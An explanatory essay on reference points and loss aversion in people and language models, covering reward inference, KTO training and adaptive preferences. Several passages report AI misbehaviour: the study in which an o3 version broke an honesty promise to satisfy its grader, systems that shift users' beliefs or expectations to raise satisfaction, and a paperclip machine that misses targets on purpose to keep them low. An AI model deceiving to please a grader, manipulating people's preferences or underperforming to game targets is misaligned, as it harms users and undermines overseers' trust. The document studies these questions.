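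Valuing options relative to others in the same situation helps people tell similar options apart, but misleads them when an option is taken out of its original pair. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* found both effects, and people's choices best fitted a model in which each situation has its own reference point and range of payouts. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* found that a relative model predicted activity in the brain's valuation regions better than an absolute one, although the two models make similar predictions.

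*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* offers a rival explanation. People may learn the absolute payout and add an all-or-nothing internal bonus whenever they pick the best available option. They would then be pursuing both money and success, rather than measuring money from a reference point.

### Language models at the slot machines

Language models are an awkward test of what a fixed reward does. Most of their training is predicting human text without reward, and rewards come later. In the experiments that follow, the "rewards" are only amounts of money in the prompt, and the model's weights don't change as it plays.

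Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, turned the slot-machine task into text and gave it to four models in December 2023 and January 2024. All past payouts were listed before every choice, so the task did not require memory. The two weaker models hardly learned which machine was better even within a pair, so the researchers analysed the later choices of only GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B. The table shows how often these two chose the machine that paid more, in 30 runs for each kind of prompt.

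| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $21 over $18 | GPT-4 Turbo, $33 over $18 | Llama 2, $21 over $18 | Llama 2, $33 over $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of payouts | 17% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Rate your feelings first | 30% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Estimate your winnings first | 97% | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| Differences spelled out | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Each payout on its own line | 87% | 100% | 50% | 87% |

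Given a plain list, GPT-4 Turbo usually picked the $18 machine over the $21 one. When the prompt included an instruction to first estimate how much each machine would pay, the mistake almost disappeared. The same instruction reduced the bias in people but didn't remove it. When the list showed that one machine had paid "3 dollars more" than its partner, both models did much worse, and Llama 2 chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs.

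The models therefore had the information and could use it. Hayes and colleagues can also rule out habit, which may contribute to the human result, because the prompts never included which machines the model had chosen before. They rule out an internal bonus for success because they assume that language models have no goals of their own, but their experiment doesn't test this assumption.

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) extended the work to five tasks and four models. Spelling out the differences raised accuracy within the original pairs from 75% to 82%, but lowered it in later choices from 77% to 73%. The fitted $\omega$ averaged 0.13 with a plain list and 0.26 with the differences spelled out. In the eight-machine task, an $\omega$ of 0.13 is just enough to reverse a gap of $3, and 0.26 would reverse gaps of up to about $7. These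 values are averages over very different tasks, but they roughly match GPT-4 Turbo's earlier mistakes.

The follow-up also tested Gemma-7B, a *base model*, which is trained to predict text but not trained further to follow instructions or please users. An ideal player would choose the machine with the higher relative value 62.5% of the time, because that machine often pays more too. Gemma chose it 61% of the time with a plain list and 91% of the time with the differences spelled out. The plain-list rate is no higher than the ideal player's, although Hayes and colleagues call the bias robust. The prompt also changed the model's internal activity. With the differences spelled out, relative value predicted the activity of 72% of the units in the final layer, up from 3%, while the share for absolute value fell from 19% to 2%.

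### How gains and losses rate in newer models

In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg tested nine models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. They asked the models to rate from −50 to +50 how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, and had them choose between gambles and certain amounts. They had also tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, that February. Each model played the part of at least 30 participants.

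The choices showed little loss aversion, with estimates of λ ranging from 0.88 to 1.59 across models. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the certain amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, most models took the certain amount, which shows caution about risk rather than a greater weight on losses.

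Marks and Vollberg contrast these figures with human estimates of around 2, but human λ is also close to 1 at such small stakes, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

When models rated feelings about each outcome in a separate prompt, they usually gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. Eight of the nine models showed this pattern overall, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, showed it only above about £2. People who rated the same amounts had shown no clear difference in strength between gains and losses.

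The size of an outcome hardly affected these separate ratings, but it had a large effect when the models could compare outcomes. The researchers tested this in GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 and described each rating curve by an exponent, like the 0.88 in prospect theory. An exponent of 1 means ratings are proportional to the amount.

| How the model rated outcomes | Exponent | Rating for £12 compared with £1 |
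|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 0.16–0.20 | about 1.5 times as strong |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 2 to 4 times |
| All 40 in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 9 to 11 times |

The same pattern appeared when the outcomes were rises and falls in a share price. The stronger rating for gains mostly disappeared when the model rated everything together, and in the case of wins and losses, Kimi K2.5 then rated losses slightly more strongly.

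The same £1 win gets a different rating depending on what else is in the prompt. This may be closer to rescaling than to a contrast effect, because a model that has to fit 40 outcomes onto one scale needs to leave room for the larger ones. The ratings also did little to explain the models' choices. In most cases, money alone predicted the choices at least as well as a statistical model built from the reported feelings.

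Other tests of recent models give similar results on loss aversion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds a λ of about 1 in versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which covers GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among others, warns that gambles in which every outcome is a loss can't separate λ from a parameter for how decisively the model chooses. An estimate of λ is therefore meaningful only if the gambles mix gains with losses, as some of Marks and Vollberg's did.

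### When a story supplies the reference point

Besides loss aversion, another sign of a reference point is a switch from caution with gains to gambling with losses. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) looked for this switch in GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each of his stories had a gain version and a loss version, and offered a safe, a medium and a risky option with the same average result.

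In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% when the score was level. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models chose the safe option 87% of the time when the story was about losses and 42% when it was about gains. In a story about a business merger, it made little difference whether the story was about losses or gains. In a maritime crisis, the models matched the other side's moves 75% of the time when facing a loss and 45% when facing a gain, but almost never escalated.

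The sports result can be explained without a reference point. A coach who is 15 points down with two minutes left should take risks, because a safe play loses the game for certain. The options in the story differed only in how many further points they might prevent, so none could win the game, but the models seem to have responded to the usual logic of such games. One of GPT-4o's explanations described the risky play as the only realistic chance to change the score.

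Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problems in mathematical notation. Both said every time that the options were equally good, whether the numbers described gains or losses. In the answers he prints, o3 assumed that value is proportional to the gain or loss, which makes the options equal by arithmetic. But the framing effect was absent even when he made the models pick an option. He concludes that the framing effects come from the language of the stories. Reasoning didn't remove them, since o3 often calculated that the options were equal and then chose according to the story.

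*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports that earlier models also shifted their preferences towards whatever the prompt described as the status quo, as people do.

### Copying a bias from a page

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested directly whether GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 copy the choices they read about. They told the models about an invented experiment in which most people had either avoided losses or sought out gambles, then offered the models the same coin flips. After reading about people who avoided losses, GPT-4o had an average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of about 1.24 and Qwen 1.74. After reading about people who sought out gambles, GPT-4o averaged 1.07 and Qwen about 0.93. The size of the invented experiment, 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference.

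The models also copied choices that revealed no preference for one currency over another. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that two currencies had equal value and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, which showed only that people preferred the larger amount. Both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, and in its explanations GPT-4o always treated the example as evidence that people liked Tenits better.

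In the last study, the models read the abstract of a real paper on loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Qwen's λ changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. This is the most striking result, but it is weaker evidence of copying than the invented experiment. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so a model that followed this instruction would have little choice but to base its answers on the abstract.

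GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 when it was given no paper to read. Its training text must have contained many statements that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, yet it hardly behaved that way until it was given a paper that reported loss aversion.

### Human text, context or uncertainty

Relative valuation as a response to uncertainty explains the foraging animals' behaviour well, and it might seem to explain the slot machine results too. For example, one fruit tree might yield 18 kilos beside a neighbour that yields 15, while a tree in another orchard yields 21 beside a neighbour that yields 24. If the second orchard has better soil, the tree that yields 18 may be the better one to plant at home. Similarly, a learner that only sees two machines as a pair can't be sure how much of the payout comes from the machine and how much from the setting.

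However, the prompt stated that some machines pay more than others and didn't mention settings. When GPT-4 Turbo had to estimate its winnings, it chose the machine that paid more, which it wouldn't have done if it had treated the pairs as if they differed in some hidden way. Uncertainty is therefore a poor explanation for this bias in language models, though it is still a good reason to expect contrast effects in agents that train in changing environments.

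Copying from human text explains more. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, rated gains more strongly than losses, so the pattern can't come only from later training that rewards cheerful answers. Marks and Vollberg suggest that it comes from language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. They treat the base model's result as preliminary because its test used an older prompt that didn't state the odds. The evidence that leanings from text can survive later training is firmer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers, and found that those built on Llama favoured words about agency while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion. It traced the difference to the base models.

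But language models have rated gains above losses, reversed the framing effect in one story, and lost it in mathematical notation, which they would not do if they simply reproduced human habits. Their behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gives an extreme case with three slot machines, each with a fixed payout that a single try reveals. Changing only the machines' names moved language models from nearly perfect choices to nearly the worst possible.

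The language-model results probably arise because human text supplies many associations and the prompt determines which of them affect the answer. The words "3 dollars more" strengthen an association between a machine and winning, while a request for an estimate in dollars leads the model to use arithmetic instead. If this explanation is right, these models don't carry a stable reference point from one situation to the next, unlike a person who compares every salary with last year's.

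This conclusion is firmer for loss aversion than for the slot machines, because the slot-machine experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024 that developers have since replaced. Newer models that reason before answering may estimate the payouts without being asked, which would remove the bias. But this may not happen, since the reasoning models Payne tested were no less sensitive to framing than the others.

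### What training rewards and what a model pursues

None of these experiments shows what goals the models have. A model could choose by relative value because of a quirk in how it processes a list, and pursue a different goal when it works as an agent. Nor can anyone infer a model's goals from its reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model aims to satisfy its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers in training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other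 learned the reverse.

They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The copies were of versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. In an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

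The late version was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Turner argued that trained systems usually don't come to want reward. This model may be an exception, although the test can't show whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model may follow its grader in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. The shift happened within a single training run, and finding it took an experiment on the trained models.

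## Inferring what people want when their reference points move

Researchers learned what OpenAI's model was pursuing by training two copies of it on opposite beliefs. Nobody can do that to a person, so a machine meant to serve people has to infer what they want from what they choose and say. *Reward inference*, or *inverse reinforcement learning*, works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two original motivations for the method: to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward to pursue.

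How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its use. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that a robot that copies an expert only has to perform well, even if it is wrong about what the expert wanted. A system meant to find out what someone wants has to get those wants right.

Every method needs an assumption about how goals lead to choices. The usual one, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that people tend to choose the option with the higher reward, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger:

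$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[r(A)-r(B)]}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward of an option and $\beta$ is how consistent the person's choices are. The reward depends only on the option, so the formula does not include a reference point.

### One mug, two values

Suppose a woman values a mug at 6 for its own sake and each dollar at 1. She also feels gains and losses relative to what she has now, and losses count double (λ = 2 and $\eta$ = 1 in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula). If she buys a mug at price $p$, she gains 6 + 6 = 12 and loses $p + 2p = 3p$, so she will pay up to $4. If she owns the mug and sells it at price $p$, she loses 6 + 12 = 18 and gains $p + p = 2p$, so she wants at least $9.

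An observer who assumes a fixed reward will infer that the mug is worth 4 to her from her purchases and 9 from her sales. If it sees both, it will settle on a number in between and treat the differences between that number and her choices as noise, although she is consistent. If someone then offers her $7 for the mug, an assistant that has learned the value 9 will refuse on her behalf. The sale would feel bad at first (14 − 18 = −4), but once she was used to having the money instead of the mug, she would be better off by 1.

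An observer with the right model can work out that the mug is worth 6. The two prices, 4 and 9, are two thirds and three halves of the mug's value, so the value is the square root of 4 × 9. But the prices don't show which model is right. If she feels gains and losses in mugs but not in money, the mug is worth 2 and λ is 3.5. If the gap between the prices comes from inertia, as David Gal suspects, λ could be 1 and the mug could be worth anything from 4 to 9.

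When a learner's reference point moves, an observer who assumes the reward is fixed can even mistake something the learner likes for something it dislikes. The loss-averse learner described earlier turned down a one-off bonus to avoid the letdown afterwards, and such an observer would conclude that the learner dislikes bonuses. The learner would refuse a larger bonus even more firmly because the letdown would be larger, so further observations would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

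### When irrationality helps the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much damage such mistakes do. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the answer. Each simulated person followed an altered version of the *Bellman equation*, the rule that sets a state's value to the reward of the best next step plus the discounted value of what follows. The eight alterations included short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The observer was given the person's alteration and had to infer which of 64 possible rewards the person had.

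In 20 small random worlds, seven of the eight irrationalities, at some strength and with enough data, made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. A driving simulation shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four rewards tested, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. Watching that driver gave the observer about half the information it needed to identify the reward with certainty.

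Chan and colleagues then gave the observer a wrong model, in which everyone is Boltzmann-rational. Its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Giving the observer the type of irrationality but not its strength was often enough to avoid this.

In the random worlds, only the irrationality based on prospect theory never helped. It also measured gains and losses from a fixed zero, so the simulated person was a fixed-reward learner with a nonlinear reward scale. The encouraging result is therefore little evidence about people whose reference points drift.

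*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) later examined how accurate the model of the person has to be. It proved that a tiny error in the model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, though the proof needs a contrived person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees. It also proved that, under a smoothness assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the assumption rules out people who turn away from an option as its reward rises and then turn back to it. Tests with simulated biases and with real people playing a moon-landing game supported the second result. But leaving out the reference point is a large error, which in the mug example produces two estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

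A different approach is to give some choices less weight. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a language model's answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to estimate how likely each human choice is to reflect a bias, and sets $\beta$ lower when a bias is more likely. Suppose one answer's reward is higher by 2. With $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that people will choose that answer 88% of the time, so a choice of the other answer is strong evidence that the reward difference is wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, the prediction is 55%, so the same choice is only weak evidence.

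The method made trained models less likely to prefer biased answers, even when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by three to one. However, the test questions had correct answers, and a mug has no correct price. The estimate moves towards whichever of the woman's prices is trusted more, her buying price of 4 or her selling price of 9. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions a more ambitious alternative of learning a model of the biases themselves.

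The raters' reference points may also move while they work. After twenty poor answers, for example, a mediocre one may look good. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes like this in a rater's state distort the labels and carry over into the trained model.

### Training a language model with prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, puts a version of prospect theory into the training objective. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for feedback that consists of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which is cheaper to collect than comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the value is

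$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if people approved of } y \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if they disapproved} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy, so $r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become. The S-shaped curve $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ replaces the powers in the original value function, and $\beta$ now sets how sharply the curve bends. Training raises the average of $v$.

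The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the model's own answers, which measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. Suppose an approved answer has become about 1,100 times more likely ($r = 7$), $z_0$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. With $\lambda_D = 1$, the value is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. If $z_0$ had also risen to 7, the value would be 0.5. The model therefore gains little from crude changes that affect all its answers, and has to learn what distinguishes the approved ones. The algorithm estimates $z_0$ by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts, and treats it as a constant in each update.

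A gain in this formula is a change in the model's probabilities. The formula doesn't include what the rater expected or had just read, so KTO doesn't solve the mug problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues also acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles over money.

As a training method, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still beat DPO on one model after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers. They also changed the formula one part at a time and tested the trained models on mathematics problems and mixed reasoning problems.

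| Version | Mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Disapproved answers count double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Approved answers count double | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| No reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |

KTO weights approved and disapproved answers equally by default, so it normally runs without loss aversion. Giving disapproved answers double weight, as in classic loss aversion, made these scores much worse. When the numbers of approved and disapproved answers differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the approved ones 1 to 1.5 times as much total weight. They suggest that giving disapproved answers more total weight may be better for tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad answers matters most. The curve was essential, and the reference point added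 about four percentage points.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, then explained learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down without using psychology. They trained the model to classify answers as approved or disapproved, and proved that doing this well also keeps DPO's error low. Their method performed about as well as DPO and KTO on paired data. It also has a reference point, halfway between the average rewards of approved and disapproved answers, but they chose it because it tightens the bound in their proof. They didn't test unequal weights.

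Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, moved the psychological explanation from losses to probabilities. They showed that a standard way of limiting updates in training distorts probabilities much as prospect theory's decision weights do. With this distortion built in, training on stored answers matched training on fresh ones at following instructions. They assume, without measuring it, that people misjudge how likely a language model's answers are in the same way they misjudge the odds of a gamble. The original comparison of weights is still the best evidence on whether KTO needs loss aversion, and it suggests that KTO doesn't.

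### Choices, feelings, forecasts or reflection

Even with a perfect model of the woman with the mug, an assistant would have to decide what to aim for. Her choices imply a value of 4 or 9, depending on what she owns, and the lasting value is 6. The assistant could aim for what people choose, what they feel, what they forecast they will feel, or what they endorse on reflection.

People with a chronic illness often rate life with it higher than healthy people who imagine having it do. Suppose that, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health, patients rate life with an illness at 0.7 and the public rates it at 0.4. A health service can either cure one patient for ten years or give another patient ten more years of life with the illness. Using the public's rating, the cure adds 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 healthy years and the longer life adds the equivalent of 10 × 0.4 = 4. Using the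 patients' rating, the cure is worth 3 and the longer life 7. An AI adviser would therefore recommend the cure if it learned from the public, but the longer life if it learned from patients.

Members of the public are predicting what the illness would be like, and they may forget that people adapt. The patients know what it is like, but they may have lowered the standard they rate against, and the panel studies found large, lasting drops in satisfaction after severe disability. A patient who rates life at 0.7 might still accept a dangerous operation to be cured, so choices may not match either group's ratings. But choices are not always a better guide than feelings, since the cocaine users worked for a dose they called worthless.

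*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes proposals for AI systems to aim at what people would want if they were better informed or had thought harder. That would help a healthy person who doesn't know how well patients cope, but it helps less when someone's values have changed. After ten years of illness, a former athlete may care more about friendship and disagree with her younger self, even if both know all the facts.

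### The case for and against human reward functions

If people's choices, feelings and forecasts all shift with their circumstances, a machine might instead aim for the innate rewards from which people learn their other values. The philosopher Patrick Butlin examines this idea in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat things such as food, company and injury as good or bad when learning. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. Butlin judges any target by whether a life that scores highly on it would be good for the person living it.

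Reward functions seem at first to be a fairly good guide to what people want. They are more fundamental than learned values, which depend on the circumstances a person happened to encounter. A life with high reward would contain plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. If making progress in learning is also rewarding, as some psychologists and computer scientists argue, such a life would contain knowledge and skill too.

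Butlin first objects that an animal's brain has to generate reward, whereas in the textbook account of reinforcement learning the environment supplies it. Stimulating the brain directly could therefore produce a "high-reward" life with nothing else in it. If pleasure is reward, a lifetime of pleasant simulation would also score highly, and many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. Finally, the brain seems to use several learning systems. If each has its own reward function, there is no single function to aim for, and human valuing may not fit the reinforcement-learning framework at all.

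If human reward is partly relative, it is a worse target for a machine, which could raise someone's score by lowering what they compare their life with. Like brain stimulation, this would fail Butlin's test because the score would go up without the life getting any better. His objections seem decisive against using reward functions as the whole target, but the functions could still be used as evidence, for example that an isolated person who says he is content may be missing something.

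### Is loss aversion a mistake?

An assistant that manages someone's money has to decide whether to copy their loss aversion or correct it. The case for correcting it is clearest over many decisions. Someone who refuses a hundred coin flips that each win $150 or lose $100 gives up $2,500 on average to avoid a less than 2% chance of losing money overall. Their choices may also change when someone describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, which is hard to defend as a considered preference. Horter and colleagues add that people rely on mental shortcuts partly because they are short of time, and a machine needn't reproduce the results.

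On the other hand, the pain of a loss is a real harm to the person who feels it. Caution about losses can also be correct for someone with a fixed reward. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies a planner that maximises its expected total reward but can fall into a catastrophic state. Near that state, the planner plays safe when its prospects are good and takes risks when they are poor, much as people do with losses in prospect theory. A tenant with just enough money for the rent has good reason to refuse the $150 bet, and an assistant that treated her refusal as a mistake to correct could get her evicted.

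The case for correcting loss aversion is strongest for small, repeated bets that the person can easily afford, but people also show the least loss aversion on those bets. For large, one-off losses, λ is higher, but the person is also more likely to have a good reason to refuse. A sensible default is therefore to respect the refusal, show the person what such refusals cost over many decisions, and change course only if they agree. A standard correction with λ = 2.25 would be a bad substitute, since later estimates are lower and individuals vary widely.

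### Satisfying people by lowering their expectations

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished these preferences from ones that come from learning. If someone lowered the branch, a fox that had merely adapted would want the grapes again, while one that had tasted them and found them sour would still dislike them. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that adaptive preferences make satisfaction a poor measure of justice, because people who have been deprived for a long time may come to want only what they can get.

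This distinction also keeps us from dismissing patients' contentment. Someone who finds that life in a wheelchair can be good has learned something the public doesn't know. But if she says she doesn't mind staying indoors and changes her mind as soon as the building gets a ramp, her earlier answer was a poor guide to what she wanted.

An AI system could produce adaptive preferences on purpose. The earner who expects 55,000 and gets 50,000 has a utility of 40 in the earlier formula. If a careers assistant first persuades him to expect 45,000, the same job gives him 50 + 5 = 55. To reach 55 without changing his expectations, the assistant would have to find him a job that pays 5,000 more. If its training rewards satisfaction, it will tend to learn whichever method is easier. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed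 preferences might be respecting people's agency or shaping what they want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how common training objectives encourage this. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates at first (−100), but seeing them turns him into a believer who loves them (+100 each time). A system that scores each step by Bob's current opinion will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. One that scores every step by his initial opinion won't convert him, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one.

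Adding Bob's opinions to the state makes this a standard problem mathematically, as adding the reference point did for relative rewards, but it doesn't settle whether to judge the result by his earlier or later opinions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. We also can't use the mathematics to tell manipulation from education, since the same numbers could describe a student who hates a subject until he understands it.

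Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, already face this problem. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) simulated users who come to like whatever they see often. One recommender showed them only items in the direction their tastes were already moving. It achieved higher ratings and more variety than a standard recommender that provably strikes the best balance between the two when tastes are fixed. It did so by moving users' tastes in circles, which neither measure could detect.

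In their model, hedonic adaptation works against such steering because it pulls tastes back to a fixed baseline whatever the system shows. A drifting reference point would instead let a system lower people's expectations and keep them low. The simulations don't show which better describes real users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting, before a recommender is deployed, how it will change its users, and penalising changes that stray too far from those considered safe. In simulations, the changes that penalised recommenders caused were much closer to the safe ones. Someone would still have to decide which changes to expectations are safe. A ban on lowering expectations would be too strict, because a careers assistant that truthfully tells the earner that no employer will pay him 55,000 also lowers his expectations, and he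 is better off knowing.

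## Whether an AI system's own reward should adapt

An AI careers assistant can account for a client's shifting expectations without its own reward shifting in the same way. Some researchers still think an AI system would be safer if its reward faded with repetition, as human pleasure often does. Others worry that nothing would satisfy such a system for long.

On the hopeful view, adaptation restrains an agent because each further unit of the same thing brings less reward, so the agent loses interest long before it has turned everything into that thing. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta favour goals modelled on bodily needs such as warmth, where too much is as bad as too little. They argue that a goal with a comfortable range gives an agent less reason to go to extremes.

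One worry is that adaptation would keep an agent seeking more, because each success would soon feel ordinary. An article in Scientific American suggests that an advanced AI's demand for engagement could grow rapidly, and that confining it without entertaining it could lead to boredom and harmful behaviour. This is speculation, and the article itself says that future machines may never be bored.

### Fading rewards and rising targets

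Both views can be right, because they are about different rewards. Suppose a machine can make up to 1,000 paperclips a day, and each takes 1 unit of effort. The table shows how many it makes under four invented rewards.

| Reward | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 10 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for every clip | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 for the day's first clip, then 20% less for each further one | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
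| −3 for each clip short of a target that rises by one a day | 5 | 6 | 14 | 104 |
| −3 for each clip short of five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the fading reward, the fifth clip earns a reward of 1.23 and the sixth would earn 0.98, which is less than the effort it takes. The machine therefore stops after five clips and starts again the next day, when the reward for a first clip is back to 3.

The machine reaches full capacity on day 996. Because its target keeps rising, it falls further short every day after that, so it has more and more to gain from a second factory.

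The fixed target of five clips gives something like contentment without adaptation. Five clips earn the same reward on day 100 as on day 1, and a sixth adds none. But a bounded goal isn't automatically safe. If effort didn't reduce its reward, a machine that could never be completely sure of its count would have a reason to keep recounting.

In an endless task, a reward that habituates evenly, of the kind analysed earlier, does not change the agent's choices, so it neither restrains the agent nor pushes it to do more. A machine rewarded for making 1,000 clips a day would keep making them for a smaller reward.

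The engine also works only if the agent can't hold its target down. Suppose each day's target is one more than the previous day's output. If the machine makes one clip too few today, it loses 3 for missing the target and saves 1 in effort, a net loss of 2. But every later target is then one clip lower, which saves it 1 a day from tomorrow on. With a discount factor of 0.9, those savings are worth 9 today. A farsighted machine would therefore miss its target on purpose instead of continually raising its output, as only a short-sighted one would.

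### Motives that change with the body

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that hunger, thirst and the hedonic treadmill prove that a controller can safely change a learner's motives while the learner is running.

Animals look for food when they are hungry and stop when they are full. Simple feedback loops, many of them in the hypothalamus, a small brain region, raise and lower the value of food. Millidge finds this hard to reconcile with the standard account of habit learning, in which an animal stores which actions have led to reward. On that account, the animal should have to relearn its habits when the reward changes. He doubts that planning solves this problem, since insects have such loops but lack a cortex, which he associates with planning in mammals. He concludes that evolution must have found a simple learning algorithm with adjustable goals, and that engineers might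 build one too. They could then reduce an AI's motivation when it was pursuing a goal too hard or was unsure what its goal should be.

The main experiment behind this is by Kent Berridge and Mike Robinson, and Steven Byrnes describes it in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* (2024). The rats had never been short of salt. In a test cage, a small stick sometimes popped out of the wall with a sound, and the rats then got a squirt of very salty water in the mouth. They learned to shrink from the stick. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats of salt. The next time the stick appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it.

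*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that salt suits this test because laboratory animals almost never run short of it. An experimenter can therefore create a need that the animal has never felt before. With food or water, the animal might just remember that eating or drinking helped last time.

Millidge suggests that the brain learns a separate forecast for each kind of reward, then adds them up using weights that depend on the body's needs. Suppose a rat has learned that one lever brings 4 units of sweetness and another 6 units of salt. With a weight of 1 on sweetness and −1 on salt, the levers are worth 4 and −6. When the rat runs short of salt, the weight on salt changes to 1. The levers are now worth 4 and 6, so the rat switches to the salt lever without any new learning. The forecasts are based on the rat otherwise behaving as before, so they give it a sensible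 next step but not necessarily the best long-run plan.

He also hopes engineers could blend whole policies in this way. But a commenter on his essay pointed out that a driver torn between turning left and turning right shouldn't steer between the two.

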